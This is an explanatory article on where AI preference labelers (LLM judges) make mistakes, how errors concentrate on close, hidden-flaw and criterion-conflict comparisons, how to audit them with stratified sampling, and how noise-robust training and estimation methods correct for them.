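# Where AI preference labelers make mistakes, and which noise-robust training methods can correct them

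## What an AI preference label is and what counts as an error

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers train language models on large numbers of these labels because many qualities they want in a response, such as tone, helpfulness and safety, are hard to write down as one correct answer but much easier to recognise when comparing two responses. People supplied the labels at first, but language models now supply many of them. A model used this way is called an AI labeler, or judge. It reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make one comparison.

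### From two responses to a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a procedure that still illustrates AI preference labeling well. They gave a language model an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, and a text with two candidate responses, ending the prompt where the answer should come. They took the probabilities of the next token being "1" or "2" and rescaled them to add up to one. The result is a soft label, such as 0.6 for response 1 and 0.4 for response 2. Rounding it to a hard label would record only that response 1 won. Because the order of the responses can sway a judge, they ran every comparison again with the order reversed and averaged the two results.

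The labels were good enough to train on. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on them to those of the starting model 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human labels was 73%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labeling costs less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

Later pipelines differ mostly in how they pick the pair. For the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4, developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge (gpt-oss-120b) score them, and labeled the highest scorer "chosen" and the lowest "rejected" (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Thomson* (2026) describes a judge that compares responses two at a time under criteria written for each domain. The response with the most wins is chosen, and the rejected one is often the runner-up. This difference matters for errors because pairing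 the best response with the worst should leave a wide quality gap, meaning one is much better by the reference standard, while pairing the best with the runner-up will often give a close comparison.

Some datasets mix pairs labeled by a judge with pairs labeled without one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the 260,000 pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of them, with responses drawn from 23 models. In another 125,000, a large model's response was assumed to be better than a small model's. In *Olmo 3* (2025), training on such pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on the MATH benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6.

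### How a model learns from the labels

Most of the training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into odds:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward, a number for the quality of response A to the prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards, because only the difference matters and adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

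A reward model estimates r. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training maximises the probability of the recorded labels by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Reinforcement learning then trains a second language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

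Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. They began from a known result about that penalised objective: the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is the DPO loss, which involves only language models:

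L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(w|q) / π_ref(w|q) ) − β log( π_θ(l|q) / π_ref(l|q) ) ) ]

- q is the prompt, w the chosen response and l the rejected one.
- π_θ(w|q) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to w after q.
- π_ref is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting model.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model to the reference.
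- E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset, and log is the natural logarithm.

The expression inside σ is the margin, which is the difference between the scores that the trained model implicitly gives the two responses. At the start of training, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the margin rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626.

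Neither loss has a term for the chance that the label is wrong (corrected losses add one). DPO also puts the most weight on comparisons where the model disagrees with the label. Each comparison's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.05 at a margin of +3 and 0.95 at −3. This is sensible when the model is wrong, but *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is harmful when the label is wrong, because the wrong label gets more weight the more firmly the model has learned the right answer. At a margin of −3, a wrong label gets about twenty times the weight of a correct label on which the model is equally confident.

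### Wrong compared with what

A preference label counts as an error only when it disagrees with a reference label, which can come from human raters or from an objective check such as the known answer to a maths problem. The choice of reference can change the error rate a great deal. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, which uses expert human preference as the reference, and JudgeBench, which uses objective correctness. GPT-4o matched the reference on 83% of MT-Bench comparisons but only 67% of JudgeBench ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 matched it on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons and 96% of JudgeBench ones. The benchmarks also contain different prompts, so the reference does not explain the whole gap, but an error rate measured on one benchmark does not carry over to the other.

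Human reference judgments also vary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use "noise" only for errors added to any real uncertainty about the label. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, turn this into a two-step model of labeling. A verdict reflecting true preferences favours A with probability p, then flips with probability ε, so the recorded label favours A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). If 70% of people really prefer A and a fifth of verdicts flip, 62% of labels favour A. The other 38% favour B, which is almost twice the flip rate, because many of those labels are honest minority opinions. Counting errors therefore requires one fixed reference verdict per comparison, such as the majority verdict of a panel.

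In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate 6% noise in UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, and 48% in SHP, which has human labels. They used Cleanlab, a tool that automatically flags suspicious labels. A flagged label is worth rechecking, but it hasn't been compared with an independent reference, so these figures don't establish that AI labels are eight times cleaner than human ones.

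When two responses are equally good, a label preferring either one is neither right nor wrong, though it can look like an error. Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie, so pipelines often force a winner. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback gives some chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the recorded winner arbitrary. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with older variants that give ties their own probability.

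A tie is also different from an undetermined comparison, in which each response is better on some criterion and nobody has specified how to weigh the criteria against each other. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. More generally, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) warns that a single reference label is misleading when an item has more than one correct rating.

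A judge can also be inconsistent, giving different verdicts on the same pair of responses. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 pairs 50 times. On average, about 14% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. The judges ran at temperature 1, the default for the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 0, which removes most of that randomness, they were more consistent but still contradicted themselves on some pairs. The study is a stress test, since Yagubyan paired responses of similar quality and shuffled the order within each pair, so some of the inconsistency comes from position bias.

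### The flip rate

A judge that always gives the same verdict can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they retested, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it disagreed with the human experts on 19% of the MT-Bench comparisons. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar problem in essay grading. Each judge's scores were consistently off in a direction particular to that judge, so asking again made the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

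So the chance of error cannot mean the chance that the judge errs on the next call. For a fully repeatable judge, that chance is either 0 or 1 on any given comparison. The useful quantity is a share across comparisons that look alike:

f(x) = the share of labels that contradict the reference, among comparisons that look like x to the learner

A judge at temperature 0 labels 100 comparisons, each between a short correct answer and a long one with a small error. It picks the long answer in 30 of them, and would pick the same 30 if run again. If the model in training can't distinguish those 30 from the other 70, the flip rate f(x) is 0.3 for all 100, and the errors act on the model like random noise. If it can distinguish them, perhaps because only those 30 long answers have bullet points, the flip rate is 1 for the 30 and 0 for the 70. The flip rate therefore depends on both the judge and the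 model in training, and it can change when that model changes.

### Kinds of noise

The literature on noisy labels classifies errors by what the flip rate depends on. Under uniform (or symmetric) noise, the flip rate f(x) is the same constant ε for every item. Under class-conditional noise, it depends only on the true label. For example, someone labeling medical scans might miss 20% of tumours but report a tumour in only 2% of healthy scans. Under instance-dependent noise, it varies with the item's content. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that hard or ambiguous items get more wrong labels. Instance-dependent noise is harder to model than the other two types, and *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, found that most algorithms assumed that noise does not depend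 on an item's content.

For comparisons, class-conditional noise is the same as uniform noise. The two classes are "the response listed first is better" and "the response listed second is better", with flip rates ρ₁ and ρ₂. Swapping the order of the responses moves the comparison into the other class without changing the responses or the judge's mistake. A flip rate that depends only on the class must therefore be the same for both, so ρ₁ = ρ₂. Liang and colleagues make this point in passing to justify using a single rate.

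The argument still holds under position bias if the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of comparisons when the better response comes first and on 26% when it comes second. Shuffling averages these to an 18% error rate. If the pipeline instead always shows the stronger model's response first, the judge will err more often when the weaker model's response is better. The learner may be able to recognise those comparisons from their content, in which case the noise is instance-dependent.

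That leaves uniform and instance-dependent noise as the alternatives. Xu and colleagues call it ungrounded to assume that errors are unrelated to the content being annotated. Menon and colleagues describe a form of instance-dependent noise in which the flip rate is highest where the true label is least certain, and they consider this reasonable for human annotators. Both arguments rest on plausibility, so measurements are needed to determine whether AI judges behave this way.

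### An invented dataset

The table describes an invented dataset of 10,000 comparisons in three groups. In the easy group, one response is clearly better. In the close group, the quality gap is small. In the conflict group, each response wins on at least one criterion, but the developers have agreed on a trade-off rule, so each comparison still has a correct winner. The last column gives the errors that uniform noise with the same average error rate would produce.

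| Group | Comparisons | Flip rate | Wrong labels | Wrong labels under uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 5% | 300 | 1,080 |
| Close | 3,000 | 30% | 900 | 540 |
| Conflict | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | 180 |
| All | 10,000 | 18% | 1,800 | 1,800 |

An audit that reports only the average error rate would show 18% for both patterns. Under uniform noise, most labels in every group are correct, but in the invented data only 400 of the 1,000 conflict comparisons are labeled correctly. A learner that follows the majority label in those comparisons therefore learns the wrong rule. Menon and colleagues exclude such regions from their definition of instance-dependent noise by requiring f(x) to be below one half.

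The region exists only if the learner can distinguish conflict comparisons from close ones. Otherwise, the two form a single group of 4,000 comparisons with 1,500 wrong labels, a flip rate of 37.5%. Most labels in that group are right, although most labels on the conflict comparisons are still wrong. A training method that assumes a flip rate of 18% throughout overestimates the rate on easy comparisons by a factor of 3.6 and underestimates it on conflict comparisons by a factor of 3.3.

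## Measuring whether errors concentrate on hard comparisons

To distinguish the invented dataset's errors from uniform noise, an auditor has to count them separately for each difficulty group. This requires reference labels for a sample of the comparisons and a measure of difficulty that does not come from the judge being audited.

### Designing the audit

The auditor first chooses a reference to check the labels against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when the same judge family supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. It recommends using a judge from a different family, a held-out set of human labels or a verifiable check. A different judge is the weakest option, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that the errors of frontier judges from different providers correlate at 0.42 on one benchmark.

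Defining a comparison as hard when the judge contradicts itself partly guarantees that errors will concentrate on hard comparisons, because if a judge gives both verdicts on the same pair, one of them must be wrong. The definition is easy to apply, but it also misses every comparison on which the judge makes the same mistake each time.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this selection effect can be. The researchers had 21 judges compare 50,013 response pairs, then selected the 11,524 pairs on which at least a third of the judges backed the less popular response. Agreement between judges was 74.0% on the full collection and 49.8% on the selected pairs, a drop the researchers attribute to the selection. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), 359 of the 406 errors made with the most basic prompt fell on items classed as "ambiguous". This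 is evidence that errors concentrate on hard comparisons only if the judges' own verdicts weren't used to classify the items.

Better measures of difficulty come from outside the judge, such as the difference between separate human ratings of the two responses. The auditor needs the measure for all 10,000 comparisons before buying reference labels for a few hundred, so they may have to use a cheaper proxy, such as which models wrote the responses or whether the prompt has a checkable answer. A rough proxy blurs the contrast between hard and easy groups, but the error rate measured within each group is still correct for the comparisons placed in it.

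The last choice is how to sample. A flip rate f measured from n labels has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n). The table compares a simple random audit of 600 comparisons with a stratified audit that takes 200 from each group.

| Group | True flip rate | Labels, random audit | Standard error (points) | Labels, stratified audit | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 360 | 1.1 | 200 | 1.5 |
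| Close | 30% | 180 | 3.4 | 200 | 3.2 |
| Conflict | 60% | 60 | 6.3 | 200 | 3.5 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. If both audits measure a 60% error rate on the conflict comparisons, the random audit's interval runs from 48% to 72%, so the auditor can't rule out that most of those labels are right. The stratified audit's interval runs from 53% to 67%, so the auditor can rule that out. This simple interval is unreliable for rates near zero, where a Wilson interval is better. For 10 errors in 200 easy comparisons, the Wilson interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%.

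To recover the overall error rate from a stratified audit, the auditor must weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset: 0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 60% = 18%. A plain average of the three rates would give 32%. Stratifying does not reduce precision here, since the standard error of the overall rate is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the random audit.

Norman and colleagues also recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When the pipeline shuffles the order of the responses, random guessing would agree with the reference half the time, and κ simplifies to 1 − 2f. κ is then 0.90 for the easy group, 0.40 for the close group and −0.20 for the conflict group, where the negative value marks a majority-wrong region.

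### Small gaps and hidden flaws

Comparisons can be hard for two unrelated reasons. The first is that the two responses are close in quality. In a test described in a later section, GPT-5's pairwise accuracy rises from 66.3% when the quality gap is small to 94.1% when it is large. The second is that the gap is large but difficult to see. If one of two long proofs contains an invalid step, it is much worse by the reference standard, but a judge that does not check each step may find the two equally convincing.

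Benchmarks with objectively correct answers measure the second kind. *FastGuide* (2026) describes JudgeBench as pairing two responses from the same model, one of which contains a subtle factual, logical, mathematical or coding error. JudgeBench has 620 pairs, 350 written by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RewardBench 2 covers areas including factuality, instruction following, mathematics and safety. Most of its 1,865 items involve choosing the best of four responses, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), so scores on that format are not comparable with scores on pairs.

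The strongest judges now detect most of the hidden flaws in JudgeBench. In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on the 350 GPT-4o pairs with built-in reasoning switched off. Accuracy ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same judges all scored between 79% and 85% on MT-Bench, so this human-preference benchmark barely separates judges that differ widely in their ability to find mistakes. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench and close to last on JudgeBench.

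In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published scores for newer judges on a wider set of benchmarks. The table shows the mean of their 21 judges and the results for the one with the highest average accuracy, Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

| Benchmark | Basis of the reference label | Kimi-K3 | Mean of 21 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 (as pairs) | Mixed, including factuality and safety | 94.4% | 84.6% |
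| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | 93.5% | 73.2% |
| RM-Bench (hardest style pairing) | Correct but plain against wrong but polished | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| IF-RewardBench | Instruction following | 73.8% | 54.7% |
| Arena-Expert | Human votes | 59.0% | 59.6% |

Small judges still do poorly on hard comparisons. *VERA* (October 2026) reports accuracy on JudgeBench's GPT-4o pairs of 57.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge, and 62.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A developer who picks a small judge to save money will get labels on such comparisons that are only slightly more accurate than coin flips.

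The RM-Bench row contains the clearest measured example of a region where most labels are wrong. The benchmark supplies each response in three styles, from concise to detailed Markdown, and Cao and colleagues used only pairs in which the correct response is plain and the wrong one is elaborate. Mistral-Small-24B chose correctly in 29.7% of these pairs, a flip rate of 70%. A learner could easily recognise such comparisons by length and formatting. In a real training set, however, the long, formatted response is often the correct one, so the flip rate among similar-looking comparisons would be lower than in these pairs, where it is always wrong.

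Reward models have had the same weakness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists one, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, that scores 88.9% on RM-Bench's easy pairings and 42.1% on its hard ones. A later 8-billion-parameter model from the same series scores 97.6% and 93.5%, so the hard pairings don't cause such a large gap in every model.

Judges disagree most about qualities that take checking. When two of the judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they still agreed 92.5% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the correct final answer. Human grading of judges' work shows a similar pattern. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring a live shopping agent caught fabricated statistics and replies in the wrong language but missed errors that depended on the whole conversation, such as wrong cart contents. In *RealMath-Eval*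 (2026), judges marking students' mathematics often gave partial credit for reasoning that was not there.

Some errors occur because the judge lacks evidence, and supplying that evidence helps far more than using a more capable judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges with and without the source document behind an answer. Without the document, the highest balanced accuracy was 0.587, where 0.5 is guessing, and more capable judges did hardly better than less capable ones. With it, the lowest balanced accuracy was 0.775.

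### Consistency on close and far pairs

Much of the evidence on small gaps concerns consistency, meaning whether a judge picks the same response in both orders. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small judges on two collections of texts with human ratings. CLEAR contains school reading passages that teachers compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each collection, showed each judge every pair in both orders, and ranked the texts by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts.

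The table gives consistency on the quarter of pairs with the smallest human-rated gaps ("close") and the quarter with the largest ("far"). The ranking columns give the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, far | CLEAR, ranking | ASAP, close | ASAP, far | ASAP, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | .72 | .90 | .69 | .74 | .85 | .68 |
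| GPT-5.4-mini | .66 | .96 | .83 | .62 | .84 | .67 |
| Ministral-3-3B | .70 | .92 | .76 | .65 | .94 | .73 |
| Ministral-3-14B | .73 | .97 | .79 | .77 | .94 | .69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | .09 | .46 | .68 | .19 | .53 | .67 |
| Gemma-3-12B | .57 | .96 | .83 | .78 | .95 | .74 |

Every judge was more consistent on far pairs than on close ones in both collections. Gemma-3-4B reversed itself on 91% of the close CLEAR pairs and still produced a ranking about as good as GPT-5.4-nano's. Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on far pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.25 for consistency on close pairs and 0.56 for overall consistency, and neither was statistically significant with so few data points.

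Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley–Terry model. If the true rewards of two texts differ by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by |Δ|. When Δ is 0.2, the better text should win 55% of the time, and reversing the verdict changes the log-likelihood by only 0.2. When Δ is 3, it should win 95% of the time, and a reversal changes the log-likelihood by 3. Errors on close pairs therefore have little effect on a ranking.

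They checked the argument in a simulation. They drew text strengths from a normal distribution, generated human verdicts from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and built artificial judges that all agreed with the human on exactly 60% of pairs but differed in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed mostly on pairs far apart in strength produced much worse rankings than judges that disagreed mostly on close pairs. The gap shrank when they raised the agreement rate, or when the judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. Strong labelers usually agree with the reference far more than 60% of the time, so the effect on their rankings should be smaller.

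The link between gap and consistency is less clear in other experiments. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models decide which of two passages better answered a search query. The models contradicted themselves after the passages were swapped more often when the passages' human relevance grades were closer, but they also did so on nearly a third of pairs of a top-graded and an irrelevant passage. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but the rate fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

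A labeler can also give the same wrong verdict whichever order the two options appear in, and an audit that counts position flips will miss these errors. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked six open models which of two medical exam questions examinees would find harder, then compared the verdicts with real exam results. The best judge's accuracy rose above 80% for pairs with the widest gaps in difficulty, but agreement between the two orders showed no similar rise. Gemma 3 27B gave the same verdict in both orders for more than 80% of pairs, yet on those pairs it was right only 57% of the time on one exam and 54% on the other.

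### From rankings to training

The claim that errors on close pairs do little harm is only partly true for training. A ranking of 200 texts combines many judgments of each text, so a few wrong ones have little effect. In a preference dataset, a response often appears in just one comparison. If that comparison is mislabeled, only labels on similar comparisons can offset the error, and only if the errors are not all in the same direction.

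Many position errors favor one position. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself after the two texts were swapped, it had preferred the first text in 97% of cases on CLEAR and 3% on ASAP. Brocai and Becker showed the model both orders and counted a contradiction as a tie, which cancels the position preference. A pipeline that labels each pair only once has to rely on shuffling the order instead.

Preferences about content are harder to cancel. Brocai and Becker point out that a judge can rank well overall while using a bad rule, such as favouring the longer response, to settle close pairs. That judge is more worrying for training. If most of the 900 wrong labels on close comparisons in the invented dataset favour the longer response, they push the model towards longer answers, and it may give these to easy prompts too.

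The likelihood argument also changes when a model learns by gradient descent. A wrong label then disturbs training as much on a close comparison as on a far one, if we ignore differences in how the model's parameters affect the margin. Suppose the trained model gives the better response a margin of m. Replacing a correct label with a wrong one raises the loss by m, which is small for a close pair, as in the ranking argument. But each update depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the margin. That slope is σ(m) − 1 for a correct label and σ(m) for a wrong one, so the difference is 1 whatever the margin.

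Errors on hidden flaws deserve more auditing effort than their number alone would suggest, because a model that learns to prefer a polished wrong answer gives a much worse response. Preferring the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm on that prompt.

### Comparisons that are hard for people

Disagreement between human annotators is another convenient measure of difficulty, but people and LLM judges may struggle with different things. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October. The study used 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and collected the same ratings from 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters.

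They first separated difficulty from quality and strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

log( P(rating c + 1) / P(rating c) ) = summary quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for step c

Once fitted, the model predicts an expected rating for every rater, summary and criterion. The "residual hardness" of a summary on one criterion is the average distance between the actual and expected ratings. It is high when ratings are still scattered after the model accounts for quality and strictness. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to ratings from people and from judges, then compared the results.

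Human raters and AI judges agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which were hard to rate (0.15). Small models and untrained raters do not explain the difference, because it remained when the analysis included only expert raters and judges with at least 7 billion parameters. In that subset, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

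The mismatch between judges and people depended on the criterion. Counting a summary as hard when its difficulty was above the group's own median, consistency (whether the source article supports the summary's claims) was hard for judges on 75% of summaries and for people on 51%. Coherence was hard for judges on 35% and for people on 57%. The consistency result fits the benchmark results, since checking claims against a source is a search for hidden flaws. Simple features, such as the number of digits and negations in the text, predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for judges only modestly better than chance.

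Residual hardness measures how scattered ratings are, not whether they are wrong, and the study covers only one summarisation benchmark. Even so, the study is a good reason not to build strata from human disagreement alone. An auditor who did so would spend much of the budget on coherence and could miss the factual comparisons that are hard for judges.

### Judge confidence as a warning sign

In the relevance experiment by Yu and colleagues, judges were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence was a poor guide to errors. Confidence here means the probability that a judge assigns to its own verdict. On one set of queries, Gemma-3-4B's mean confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. The largest difference for any of the four models was 0.028. When a model contradicted itself after the order of the items was swapped, its confidence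 was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time.

Confidence may help find errors, although those averages rule out a simple threshold such as rechecking everything below 0.9. Gemma's confidence was on average 0.036 below 1 when it was wrong, about 1.7 times the 0.021 gap when it was right. The least confident fifth of comparisons might still contain more errors than the most confident fifth, which an auditor can check by measuring the error rate in each fifth against the reference labels. Confidence will not help find mistakes made with full confidence, which a judge with a strong preference for polished answers would tend to make.

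### Estimating results from known error rates

Once an audit has measured the judge's error rates, the auditor can use them to correct totals computed from unaudited labels. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model's responses are truly better than an old model's. Let θ be that true win rate. Let TPR be the probability that the judge picks the new model when it deserves to win, and FPR the probability that it picks the new model when it does not. The share of verdicts favouring the new model is then

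P = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ, so θ = (P − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This correction can make the estimate worse if it uses a single error rate. Suppose the comparisons are in the same proportions as in the invented dataset, and the new model truly wins 80% of the easy ones, 60% of the close ones and 30% of the conflict ones, or 69% overall. With flip rates of 5%, 30% and 60%, the judge will favour the new model in 77%, 54% and 54% of cases, or 67.8% overall. Correcting that total with the average flip rate of 18% gives (0.678 − 0.18) / 0.64 = 78%, which is less accurate than the uncorrected figure. This happens because the judge errs more often on the new model's losses than on its wins, which a single flip rate doesn't account for. Correcting each group with its own rate, then weighting by group size, recovers 69%.

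In practice, the error rates are themselves estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates θ, TPR and FPR together, using a small sample with both human and judge labels and a large sample with only judge labels. For example, an item that both label positive contributes a probability of θ × TPR, and an item with only a positive judge label contributes P. The method finds the values that make all the labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within ranges that the small sample supports.

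Shen and colleagues applied the method to failure rates, such as the share of a model's responses that are unsafe. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than existing methods', and a stratified version, which estimates separate rates for each group, cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. But if the developer fixes the error rates at wrong values, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove the bias.

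They grouped comparisons by judge confidence. This is valid for estimating a total precisely, because the small human-labeled sample measures the error rates within each group, but grouping by confidence cannot show whether errors concentrate on hard comparisons. Stratifying can also amplify sampling error, because the correction divides by TPR − FPR. For the invented conflict comparisons, that difference is −0.2, so the correction multiplies any sampling error in P by five. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the divisor is zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information about the win rate, so the reference labels are the only evidence for that group.

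## Separating wrong verdicts from undecided ones when criteria conflict

In the invented dataset, 600 of the 1,000 conflict labels count as wrong only because the developers have agreed on a trade-off rule. Without that rule, all 1,000 conflict comparisons would be undetermined, and an auditor could count errors only among the other 9,000, which would leave 1,200 errors and an error rate of 13.3% instead of 18%. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the criteria determine a winner before calling any label on a multi-criterion comparison wrong.

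### Sorting the comparisons

Pan and colleagues set out a sorting procedure in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. Someone first scores both responses on each criterion and records the difference, which is positive if A is better, negative if B is better and zero if they are equal. There are then three possibilities:

- One response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. It wins, whatever the criteria are worth. This is the strict Pareto rule.
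- The responses are equal on every criterion, so they tie.
- Each response is better on something, so the winner depends on the trade-off rule.

They illustrate a conflict with two responses to the question "How can I get to campus?" Response A mentions walking and the bus and says that walking is free. Response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | Met by | Difference (A − B) | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
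|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives two ways to travel | A only | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Says what travel costs | A only | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends a single option | B only | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Stays within 12 words | B only | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A beats B by 0.70 to 0.30 under weighting 1 and loses by the same score under weighting 2. The rubric lists the criteria without weighting them, so it is compatible with both results.

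The general test covers every weighting that the developers would accept. Let x_k be the difference on criterion k, let w_k be that criterion's weight, and let W be the set of acceptable weightings, each adding up to one. A's lead under a given weighting is the sum of w_k × x_k, so:

lowest lead = min over w in W of Σ w_k x_k
highest lead = max over w in W of Σ w_k x_k

A wins if its lowest lead over B is above zero, and B wins if A's highest lead is below zero. Otherwise the test returns no winner. When the limits on the weights are linear, such as a minimum for each criterion, two small linear programs find the lowest and highest leads.

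In the travel example, A's lead runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the comparison is undetermined. The developers could settle it by agreeing only that the first two criteria together carry at least 60% of the weight. A's lead would then be at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so A would win under every remaining weighting.

Each criterion needs a minimum weight above zero. Otherwise, a response that is better on one criterion and equal on the rest has a lowest lead of zero, and the test leaves the comparison undecided even though the winner is obvious. Weights also can't express a veto, such as "an unsafe response always loses", so a veto needs a separate check.

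Once the auditor has sorted the comparisons, a label is wrong by the rubric only if it contradicts a winner that the criteria and the trade-off rule determine. A label on an undetermined comparison may still differ from some person's overall preference. This disagreement is worth measuring separately, because the judge could not have inferred that preference from the rubric, even with a perfect reading.

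### What judges do without a trade-off rule

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judges withhold a verdict when they should. It has 4,200 pairs of short answers to 700 simple tasks, such as saying which of 66 and 11 is larger. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and a required word. One answer dominates in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal on every criterion in 289, and the other 1,345 are conflicts.

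In the main test, the judges saw only a list showing which response was better on each unnamed criterion, not the responses themselves, along with an explicit rule. Under this rule, they had to answer "undetermined" if each response was better on at least one criterion, without inventing weights or priorities or counting wins. Six open models, all running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every pair in which one response dominated or the two were equal. When the criteria conflicted, they named an unsupported winner in 9% to 81% of cases.

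| Judge | Conflicts given a winner | Share | Same winner after swapping the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 | 81% | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 | 26% | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 | 22% | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 | 18% | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 | 10% | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 | 9% | 0 |

All 577 picks that survived the swap favoured the response that won on more criteria, which is the majority rule the prompt had banned. None came from the 518 conflicts in which both responses won on the same number of criteria. These judges seem to have a consistent rule, but it explains only part of their behaviour, since about three-quarters of the 2,233 original picks did not survive. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose the first response in both orders. The test also could not reveal a preference for, say, correctness over brevity, because the lists left out the criteria's names.

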